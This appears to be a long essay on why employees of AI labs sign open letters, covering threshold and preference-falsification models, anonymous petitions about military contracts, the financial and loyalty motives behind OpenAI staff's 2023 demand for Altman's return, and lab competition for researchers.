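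The general rule is a short equation. Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion of the group that has joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the proportion whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

If 60 per cent of people have joined, the next round will include everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less. The process stops at the first point where *F*(*r*), the share of people with a threshold of *r* or less, equals *r*, the share who have already joined, because nobody else's threshold has been met. More realistic groups can be just as sensitive to small differences in thresholds. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the process stops after about six people have joined. With a standard deviation of 12.3, nearly everyone joins.

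A group can therefore fail to act even though its members are willing to. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, so each member would join a single rebel but nobody goes first. In Turner's account of Google, several senior employees similarly indicated that they would pressure the chief executive if Dean did so first. Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave over the Pentagon deal, and Google signed it in April 2026.

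Macy and Evtushenko also tested whether cascades are so fragile. In their computer simulations, people became steadily more likely to act as participation approached their threshold, instead of waiting for an exact number, so someone occasionally acted early or held back. A small amount of this randomness made outcomes more predictable, because people who acted early filled the gaps at which Granovetter's cascades stop. It could also start a cascade in a group with too few instigators, and both effects grew with the size of the group. One person's caution is therefore less likely to stop a petition at a company with thousands of employees than in a crowd of 100. But the simulated people could drop out, which is harder for someone who has signed a published letter.

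### Private views and public positions

A threshold determines when a person acts, but the act may not match her opinion. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls the difference "preference falsification": people publicly express a preference that they do not privately hold. He writes the value of taking a public position *y*, for a person whose private view is *x*, as

*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*).

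*R* is the value of the reputation that the position brings, which rises with the number of people who publicly share that position. *N* is the value of integrity, which falls as the public position moves away from the private one. Kuran leaves out any benefit from the political outcome, for a reason close to Olson's. One person has so little influence on the outcome that she treats it as given.

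Under the formula, people can misrepresent their views in either direction. Suppose a researcher mildly opposes a military contract and would lose 5 points of self-respect by hiding it. While her team is quiet, silence earns her 10 points of goodwill and signing a protest letter earns 4. She stays silent, because 10 − 5 is more than 4. Once half the team has signed, silence earns 6 and signing earns 8, so she signs. A colleague who supports the contract would lose 3 points by signing against her own view. She doesn't sign yet, because 8 − 3 is less than 6. When almost everybody has signed, silence earns 3 and signing earns 11, so she signs too. Both names are now on the letter, and readers can't tell which of the two women opposes the contract.

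Kuran developed the theory to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, 16 months before his rule ended. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition, privately doubted it could succeed. Kuran argues that many Iranians had hidden their hostility while the opposition looked weak and revealed it as the movement grew. Employees of an AI lab risk far less than the Shah's opponents did, but executives who hear few complaints could misjudge their staff for the same reason.

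Turner tried to make hidden opposition at DeepMind visible. In February 2026 he posted a message against the Pentagon's demands in an internal discussion channel, partly so that colleagues with similar doubts would know they were not alone. It received more than 125 heart reactions. A heart is easier to explain away than a signature, so it gave people a less risky way to show their opposition. Turner then privately invited the people who had reacted to sign a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. The petition went slightly against the signatories' interest as shareholders, because Google would have lost a contract if it had succeeded. Turner's account does not show how many of them had objected before they read his message, or what people who did not react thought.

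Kuran's theory also suggests caution about near-unanimous petitions, such as the one almost all of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, because people who have not signed face the most pressure when almost everyone else has.

### How the design of a letter changes the calculation

The organisers of a letter can influence most of these costs and benefits. For example, the organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter to the leaders of Google and OpenAI about military use of AI, published their rules. They verified signatures, allowed people to sign anonymously and stated that they had no connection to any AI company or political group. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios). Their stated aim was to let employees learn one another's views and to create "shared understanding and solidarity"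 (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026).

The organisers worked at neither company, so they could start the campaign without risking a job there. No employee had to act alone at the beginning, when a cascade most easily fails.

Anonymity reduces the largest cost of signing. If it cut the chance of dismissal from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss of unvested shares would fall from $20,000 to $200. Some risk would remain because somebody has to check that an anonymous signatory works at the company, and the signatory's identity could leak. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, about half of the first 450 or so signatories withheld their names.

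An anonymous signature also brings no public approval, so someone who signs only to please her colleagues gains nothing unless she tells them. The unnamed half of the list is therefore better evidence of sincere belief than the named half, although signing anonymously carried so little risk that a mild belief would have been enough. The letter asked both companies to refuse work that could earn them money, which went against the signatories' financial interest, but most of them could expect to lose very little through the share price.

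Verifying anonymous signatures lets an employee who is waiting for 400 colleagues to sign trust a count of 400, even if she recognises nobody on the list. Without verification, anyone could inflate the total.

A letter that names none of its signatories protects them all equally but gives up the influence of well-known supporters. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*, reports on one such letter, which warned Amazon's chief executive of damage to democracy, jobs and the environment. The signatories' financial motive is mixed, because slower adoption of AI might protect their jobs while lowering the value of their shares.

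Some people will sign only once enough others have, and a published running count lets them see when that happens. "We Will Not Be Divided" had just over 200 signatures when Axios first reported on it, and Fortune put the number at nearly 900 by 10 March. A cascade could explain this growth, but so could press coverage that reached people who would have signed on the first day had they known about the letter. Counts can also mislead readers about the share of staff who signed. The first 160 or so Google signatories were fewer than one in a thousand of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees.

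Senior staff who sign can lower the risk for their junior colleagues. Dean signed the March 2026 court brief supporting Anthropic after Turner approached him, and a company would find it hard to punish junior researchers for joining its own chief scientist. Vice-presidents at Meta and Google backed the July petition on slowing AI development, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). But senior signatories may also create pressure. A researcher whose boss has signed might sign to help her next performance review, in which case the list of signatures overstates agreement.

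A modest request attracts people who would reject a stronger one. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the companies to "continue to refuse" certain demands, so people could sign without calling for the end of an existing contract or promising to resign. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the July petition as similarly conditional. It concerned slowing AI "if needed", so someone who opposes an immediate slowdown could accept it. Because such requests appeal to people with different views, a signature reveals less about what the person would support next.

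Organisers can also keep a list private until it is long enough. Kapoor and colleagues found that some campaigns revealed themselves within the company only after a certain percentage of employees had pledged support, and that some let people use pseudonyms early on. Conditional pledges would help Granovetter's second crowd, which never gets past the first rioter when its members act one at a time. If each member privately promised to join once enough others had, an organiser would discover that all 100 could act together with every condition met. In a few of the campaigns, though, secrecy made colleagues distrustful and left too few people to share the work. Most interviewees were trying to form unions, which takes far more sustained effort than an open letter.

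### Colleagues' shares and self-censorship

Equity can influence an employee's decision through the unvested shares she could lose if dismissed, and also through her colleagues' reactions. If signing lowers the expected value of her shares by $40, and 4,000 colleagues own as much as she does, it lowers the expected value of theirs by $160,000 in total. Each colleague loses too little to start a quarrel over it, but may still give her a cold look or send a sarcastic message, since either takes almost no effort.

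In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outside reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, but warn that employees may withhold information from the reviewers. Drawing on research about auditing, they say employees may do this because they fear retaliation from managers or peers, believe that speaking up will change nothing, or want to keep a high income. Workplaces can also develop a "code of silence", which employees may never openly discuss.

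The finding most relevant to equity comes from a 2020 experiment by Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues with internal auditors, who check their own company's accounts and procedures. Homewood and colleagues cite it as evidence that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. They suggest that a new model release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward at an AI lab.

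However, the auditors in the experiment faced a different choice from researchers deciding whether to sign a petition. Giving a false report is dishonest, but a researcher may decline to sign only because they disagree or are busy. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's study of stock options and whistleblowing is consistent with the experiment, but it also concerns accounting. Neither study shows that shared equity has silenced anyone at a frontier lab.

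Homewood and colleagues propose remedies that resemble the design of the February letter. They recommend anonymous reporting, private interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, which would give staff a financial reason to raise problems. An anonymous channel does little for people who think speaking up is futile, but a published count might persuade some of them that there are enough of them to be heard.

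### Inferring motives from signatures

These models show which motives would be enough to make an employee sign, but not which motives she had. In the invented lab, an employee who values acting on her conscience at $25,000 signs once 400 others have. She would do the same if she put that value on loyalty to a founder or on not disappointing her team. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes" and notes that two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics. A failed petition is equally hard to interpret, because it may mean that few people cared or that nobody wanted to go first.

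The order in which people signed would narrow down their possible reasons for signing. Someone who signed when the list had ten names had little protection and few people to imitate, so fear of standing out by not signing is a poor explanation for her signature. That fear is a much better explanation for the last person on a team to sign. Organisers who verify signatures may have a record of when each one arrived, but releasing it could help an employer identify the instigators.

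Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Staff at frontier labs have seldom had a secret ballot. If the Central Arbitration Committee orders a vote on union recognition at DeepMind, employees in London will be able to support or reject the union without their managers or colleagues knowing how they voted.

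## Loyalty to founders and the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. This looked like extraordinary loyalty to a founder, but Altman's return also rescued a share sale that was about to make many of them rich. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. His lawsuit produced more evidence about the employees' motives through internal messages, depositions (sworn interviews before a trial) in 2025 and court testimony in 2026.

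### From dismissal to reinstatement

At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors made the decision: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Brockman resigned within hours. So did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

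Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Over the weekend its lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, while its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors briefly considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. In his deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever recalled that he opposed the merger, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that practical obstacles ended the talks.

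On Sunday Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight in San Francisco, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues to run a new AI research group.

In their letter on Monday, staff called on every director to resign and on the board to reinstate Altman. Otherwise, the signatories "may choose to resign" and join him at Microsoft, according to the copy quoted by ABC13. They also complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations, PYMNTS reported, and said its members "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees".

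The letter had more than 500 signatures by 8.39 that morning in San Francisco, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). Because the letter mentions Microsoft's new subsidiary, staff probably gathered most of them overnight. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600 the same day. By mid-afternoon, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). An OpenAI engineer later put the count at 743, or 96.5 per cent of the staff, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Matches Pay For All OpenAI Workers*. Murati and Sutskever both signed, which meant Sutskever was demanding his own resignation from the board.

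On Tuesday Altman negotiated over a new board, and Microsoft executives commented on the candidates by text message. OpenAI announced his return late that night (22 November in New York). Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Fortune (2023) credited the threat of a mass departure with ending the crisis, although investors had also been pressing the board. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that some of them were considering legal action.

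### The share sale and Microsoft's promise

The letter served its signatories' financial interest. Thrive Capital was about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, nearly three times the valuation in a tender offer that April.

Shontell reported that the offer was due to close in early December, that Thrive had not yet sent the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* described Thrive as still pressing ahead, on the assumption that he would return. In both accounts, the employees' payment depended on Altman's return, which they were demanding.

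Some investors were also considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. Write-downs in the investors' own accounts would not have taken anything directly from employees, but they would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The South China Morning Post thought the investors meant to pressure the board. If so, people who wanted Altman back were deliberately increasing the financial danger to staff. Shontell also understood that a venture capital firm, which she did not name, had helped draft the employees' letter. That would make the letter partly an investors' campaign, though employees still had to decide for themselves whether to sign.

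Microsoft's promises about pay changed during the week. The letter mentioned only an assurance of jobs for all OpenAI employees. On Tuesday, after most of them had signed it, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly offered each of them a role that "matches your compensation", according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*.

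Neither promise was a contract. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* (Sohail) summarises a December 2023 Business Insider report in which employees described the agreement on pay as verbal, and one doubted that Microsoft would replace the equity they stood to lose. But Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. Divided among 770 people, that is more than $32 million each. Staff do not seem to have known the figure when they signed.

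An employee who cared only about money would therefore have preferred Altman's return to any alternative. If he came back, she could sell her shares and keep her job. Otherwise, she could stay at a company whose shares might be worthless or move to Microsoft and hope it honoured an informal promise. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on superstakeholders relies on this reasoning, although the free-rider problem applies here too.

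### Declarations of loyalty

The best evidence of loyalty predates Microsoft's public offer. In an email that weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". Pachocki and the researchers who left on Friday gave up their jobs before Microsoft had publicly offered them new ones, which is stronger evidence of loyalty than a threat to resign.

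The researchers probably stood to lose less by leaving than it seems. People of their standing could expect offers from any lab, and Shontell reported that venture capital firms had been prepared to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. Anyone who left early might have become one of its first shareholders. Scott's email is also a second-hand account, and he worked for a company that wanted Altman back. But he was writing privately to colleagues at the time and had no obvious reason to invent the messages.

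Public declarations are weaker evidence of loyalty. Before the letter came out, many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman replied to several with heart emojis. The slogan praises the staff, not Altman, so an employee with no particular affection for him could post it sincerely.

Sutskever's conduct shows how far public support can differ from private assessment. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought they should dismiss Altman. When he left OpenAI six months after the revolt, he wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence under Altman, Brockman and Murati (Fortune, 2024). He may have changed his mind, or he may have been being polite to people he was leaving. At the 2026 trial he was critical again, agreeing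 that Altman's conduct had not been conducive to any grand goal, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Foreign employees who signed the letter were not necessarily more committed than other signatories, even though they could have more to lose by resigning. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled staff, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor them, change their status or leave the country. Microsoft's job offer removed much of that risk, and signing did not commit anyone to resign. The published counts do not separate visa holders from other signatories, so it is unclear from them whether the risk deterred anyone from signing.

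### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

Some of Altman's sharpest critics inside the company wanted him back because they thought it would fall apart without him. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This fits what he wrote on the day of the letter, that he regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could "to reunite the company".

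Murati, like Sutskever, does not seem to have been a devoted follower of Altman. In her testimony, she accused him of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things, and she had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

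Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, so a director could reasonably think that closing the company might sometimes serve that mission. For employees, though, the remark meant that at least one director was willing to let their workplace disappear, which gave even those with no shares and no opinion of Altman a reason to object.

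A possible move to Microsoft raised a separate concern for people who worked on safety. If most of the staff had gone there, they would have continued their research at an ordinary commercial company, without a non-profit board that could stop it. An employee could therefore believe the board was right about Altman and still think firing him had made AI development more dangerous.

The revolt kept OpenAI together but did little to reassure safety staff such as Rosie Campbell, who worked there at the time. According to Piedmont Exedra's report on her testimony in 2026, she had joined for the mission and watched the company shift from research towards products. She worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. She left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI told her that it would dissolve her team.

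Fear of collapse is hard to separate from financial motives, because a collapse would have destroyed the value of employees' shares along with the teams and the research. Sutskever denied worrying about his equity, but the lawyer had asked about the Saturday after the dismissal. He signed the letter on Monday, when the danger to the company's value was much clearer.

### Pressure to sign and an element of bluff

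According to Sohail's summary, some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign the open letter, and others said that nobody had wanted to work at Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". It also quotes someone who thought that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake.

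These recollections come from a few anonymous people, and the one who spoke of a bluff had already left OpenAI but was still in touch with people there. According to DailyAI, insiders said that staff were ready to leave but would have looked for work at other AI start-ups. On this account, they exaggerated their willingness to join Microsoft more than their willingness to resign.

A bluff of this kind could succeed because the directors had no safe way to test it. If they had refused the demands and only half of the signatories had left, OpenAI would still have lost more than 370 people. The signatories had said only that they "may" resign, so anyone who changed their mind could have stayed without breaking their word.

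Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that employees heard they had only two choices, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. She said many wanted to save their jobs, their teams or the money they expected from the share sale. She also thought people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. In the same interview, she accused him of withholding information from the board and sometimes lying to it (Fortune, 2024). The directors felt pressure too. Toner complained that a company lawyer had used an intimidation tactic against her, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

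The incentive to sign grew as Altman's return became more likely. Early on Monday, an employee might have worried that the board would punish those who signed. By the afternoon, with more than 700 names on the list, she had more reason to worry about being one of the few who had not signed when Altman came back. Participation thresholds would also have increased the incentive to sign.

A later episode suggests such a worry was reasonable. According to *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said the company had questioned him before his dismissal about his team's loyalty and his actions during the board crisis. This account comes from someone in dispute with his former employer. The questioning also took place after the letter, so it cannot show what employees feared when they signed.

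### Testimony from people with a stake in the case

Almost everyone who has testified about the revolt had something to gain or lose. Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. At his deposition the previous October, his lawyer had instructed him not to put a value on it, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His shares gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, but he also runs a competing company that might have benefited from OpenAI's embarrassment.

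Murati had also founded a competitor. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, presumably because they expected her evidence to help him. McCauley and Toner had lost their board seats and had an interest in showing that they were right to dismiss Altman. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". If those reports were true, the two men were encouraging the revolt, but McCauley was repeating what other people had told her.

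Testimony is more believable when it goes against the witness's interest. Sutskever's shares gave him no reason to accuse Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of lying. His criticism of Altman also makes it harder to dismiss his fear that OpenAI would collapse as an excuse invented to help Altman. His denial that he worried about his equity deserves less weight because it reflects well on him and nobody can check it.

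Messages from November 2023 do not rely on later recollection, but GeekWire notes that the documents it reviewed were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Few of them come from the several hundred ordinary employees who made up most of the signatories. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but it was ruling on Musk's claims and did not have to determine why the staff had signed.

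### Altman as a rallying point

People can unite behind a leader without feeling much affection for him. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describing a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. Employees who wanted to save OpenAI could have demanded a different interim chief executive, an independent inquiry or guarantees for the share sale, but agreeing on any of these would have taken time. Bringing back Altman was a simple demand, and Thrive, Microsoft and the company's executives were already making it.

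The two explanations lead to different predictions. An employee attached to Altman himself should be willing to follow him somewhere she would otherwise not want to work. If she backed him mainly to save the company, her support should weaken once he was no longer useful for that.

Microsoft's offer was close to a test of loyalty to Altman himself, because staff could have worked for him there, with a public promise of equal pay. The employees who spoke to Business Insider disliked the idea, and one called Microsoft the biggest and slowest of the large technology companies. Many people were relieved that they did not have to go. This suggests that they wanted Altman to run OpenAI more than they wanted to work for him anywhere. But Microsoft might not have replaced their equity, so money could also explain their reluctance.

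The unity of that week also did not give OpenAI's leaders lasting authority over their employees' opinions. In 2026, some of the company's researchers openly opposed Brockman's political donations, although they or their colleagues had demanded his return along with Altman's.

### Staff who followed leaders to new companies

Employees can show loyalty more directly by leaving their jobs to follow a founder to a new lab. Seven former OpenAI leaders, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and said in his deposition that he had "a big new vision" that better suited a new company. All three labs recruited people who had worked with their founders before.

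When staff follow a departing leader, disagreement with the leaders who stay can matter as much as attachment to the one who leaves. Sutskever's memo described an earlier conflict in which Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the demands were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. A researcher who sided with Amodei might have left with him out of personal loyalty, because she shared his view of how to do the research, or because she no longer wanted to work for Altman and Brockman.

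Following a founder to a new company can also pay very well. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares by leaving, and the new company offers her 0.5 per cent of its equity. If the company becomes worth $20 billion and later investment has not diluted her stake, her shares will be worth $100 million, but she will get nothing from them if the company fails.

| Her estimate of the chance of success | Expected value of the new shares | Compared with the $2 million she gives up |
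|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 million | She loses $1 million |
| 1 in 50 | $2 million | She breaks even |
| 1 in 20 | $5 million | She gains $3 million |

Whether joining a founder's new company looks like a good investment to an employee depends largely on how good she thinks the founder is. Someone who admires Murati, for example, will probably also rate her company's chances more highly. Anthropic's earliest employees are now rich, but they could not have known in 2021 that they would be, so their wealth is not evidence that they left OpenAI for money.

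Founders also tend to invite colleagues who already trust them and want to do the same kind of work. A new lab full of a founder's former colleagues therefore shows that the founder could attract such people, but not that staff in general would follow. To judge whether they would, one would need to know how many people turned the founder down.

### Chief executives and their employees' political donations

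Research on other industries offers a way to measure a leader's influence without relying on what employees say about it. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2020) compares the political donations of chief executives and their employees. It uses official records of donations to US federal candidates and covers a large sample of companies from the S&P 1500, a stock index of American firms, between 1999 and 2014. Employees gave about three times as much money to candidates their chief executive supported as to candidates he or she did not.

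Employees and their chief executive might favour the same candidates simply because both want their company to prosper. The study tested this explanation mainly by examining what happened when the chief executive changed. If the new one supported different candidates, employees tended to redirect their donations. A company might appoint a new leader because its political situation had changed, so the researchers also looked separately at cases where the previous chief executive had died or retired, and the pattern remained. In their 2017 working paper, Babenko and colleagues also found the same pattern when they compared the same employee's donations over time, which rules out fixed personal characteristics as the whole explanation.

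The effect was stronger when chief executives campaigned openly. Employees gave a candidate roughly six to seven times more when their chief executive sent letters on the candidate's behalf or hosted fundraising events, Fedaseyeu and colleagues wrote in a summary of the study. At Murray Energy, a coal company, 95.5 per cent of employees' donations to the chief executive's favoured candidates arrived within a week of an appeal from him.

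These findings do not show that employees liked their leaders. Employees may have learned from the chief executive which candidates would help the company, or feared the consequences of giving to someone else. The working paper could neither prove nor rule out coercion. Employees whose donations differed from the chief executive's were more likely to leave, but the data do not show whether they resigned or lost their jobs. The company's share price rose more when the chief executive's candidates won than when the employees' own did, so an employee who owned many shares could profit by donating to the chief executive's candidates.

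Employees adjusted their donations to suit a successor, so the influence seems to belong to the position as much as to the person. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had two interim chief executives within three days and rallied to neither. But a founder's sudden dismissal by the board differs from a chief executive's retirement, and redirecting a donation is much easier than deciding whom to work for.

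Two other limits make the study harder to apply to frontier labs. Federal records identify only donors who give more than $200, so the study covers politically active employees and not the whole workforce. The working paper also found that employees were more likely to vote in districts where chief executives made political donations, but nearly all of that effect came from less wealthy employees and those without a college degree, and most AI researchers are in neither group.

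### Motives in a near-unanimous letter

The letter served the signatories' financial interest, so one cannot tell from it whether they signed for money or for other reasons. Someone who wanted to sell her shares would have signed it, and so would someone who admired Altman, feared for her team or did not want to stand out.

By the last count, all but 27 of the 770 employees had signed, which rules out some simple explanations. Suppose 200 employees had joined too recently to sell any shares. Even if all 27 who did not sign were in this group, the other 173 did, or more than 86 per cent. The prospect of immediate cash cannot have motivated them, although they still had unvested shares to protect. The same arithmetic applies to any other group of that size, such as people who barely knew Altman. The signatories must have had several different motives or nearly all shared one, most likely the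 survival of the company.

Other decisions that week are more informative because the people who made them risked losing money. Sutskever's large stake in OpenAI did not stop him from voting to dismiss Altman, but he testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", so he may not have foreseen any danger to the company's value. Only a handful of researchers resigned on Friday, but they knew that they were giving up their jobs and any unvested equity, so their resignations are better evidence of loyalty than the hundreds of signatures on Monday.

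A clearer test would be a case in which the employees' money did not depend on what happened to the founder. If investors had promised to buy staff shares at the $86 billion valuation whoever ran OpenAI, some of the 743 might have stayed silent. Those who still threatened to leave would have shown that they cared about something other than the sale.

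## Competition for researchers as a source of bargaining power

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together in 2023 partly because Microsoft had promised to hire them. Some researchers can make a similar threat alone. In his classic *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He argued that managers have more reason to listen to a complaint when the person making it could easily leave.

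### How an outside offer strengthens a complaint

An employee's outside option, the best job she could get if she left, makes complaining less risky. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that criticising a product launch carries a 5 per cent risk of dismissal. Her expected loss is $100,000. If a rival lab would give her $1.8 million in new shares, dismissal would cost her only $200,000, and her expected loss would fall to $10,000.

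Suppose that ignoring her request would make her 20 percentage points more likely to leave, and that her departure would cost her employer $50 million by delaying a model. Ignoring her would then cost the company $10 million on average, so it would save money by granting any request that costs less. If it could replace her for $1 million, ignoring her would cost only $200,000 on average.

A good offer elsewhere makes it safer for a researcher to speak up, but the company has a financial reason to listen only if she is hard to replace. Researchers with good offers usually are, because rivals bid most for rare skills. But an engineer with three job offers may still be easy to replace, and a brilliant researcher who is hard to replace may find it risky to leave because she is on a work visa.

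Scarcity can explain why a company listens to researchers, but not what they ask for. Noam Shazeer and Jan Leike were both highly sought after, but Shazeer found Google too cautious, while Leike found OpenAI not cautious enough. Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped build, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese article on Google's loss of researchers. Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in 2024. He said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported.

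### The recruiting war and movement between labs

In the summer of 2025, Meta was hiring for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Amodei said that Anthropic would not match them, because raising pay only for the people Meta had approached would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. He also said that employees were staying anyway. Their attachment to Anthropic could explain this, but so could its rising share price, since staff who stayed until the 2026 listing may have earned more than they would have at Meta.

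OpenAI responded to the competition by letting employees' shares vest from their first day, as Walker (2025) describes in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Technology start-ups usually have a one-year "cliff", which means new employees own none of their grant until they have worked for a year, when the first quarter vests at once. Walker, who works at Carta, a company that sells software for managing company shares, suggests that OpenAI feared missing out on a top researcher more than it feared someone leaving after six months with a lot of money.

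If a researcher's 8,000 shares vest evenly over four years without a cliff, she owns 1,000 of them after six months, worth $100,000 at $100 each, whereas with a cliff she would own none. Removing the cliff was meant to attract recruits, but it also reduces how much a new employee would lose by resigning or being dismissed.

Even a very large payment may not keep a researcher for long. Google spent about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back and made him joint leader of its Gemini models, 钛媒体 reported. The money paid for a deal with his start-up, Character.AI, so not all of it went to him. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return. In the same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, left DeepMind for Anthropic, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern,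 2026).

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's retention rates for people hired in the previous two years. Fortune (2026) published figures from the data company Zeki on how many research and advanced engineering staff each lab hired for every one who left.

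| Lab | Recent recruits who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 and has since fallen a long way. But the ratio depends on how many people a lab hires as well as how many leave. If two labs each lose 100 of their 1,000 researchers in a year, their staff are equally likely to leave, but the lab that hires 200 has a ratio of 2 and the lab that hires 2,200 has a ratio of 22. SignalFire also thought that some of the movement to Anthropic was to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable new start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

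Neither source records why people moved. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 may have preferred its approach to safety, but she also acquired shares that later became very valuable. Personal ties to a founder do not always keep people at a company. In January 2026 several researchers left Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, which had raised about $2 billion the previous July. Fortune (2026) reported that at least one was going to OpenAI.

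### When the critics leave

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. If a state school declines, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to private schools. The school then loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it, leaving parents who are less likely to complain.

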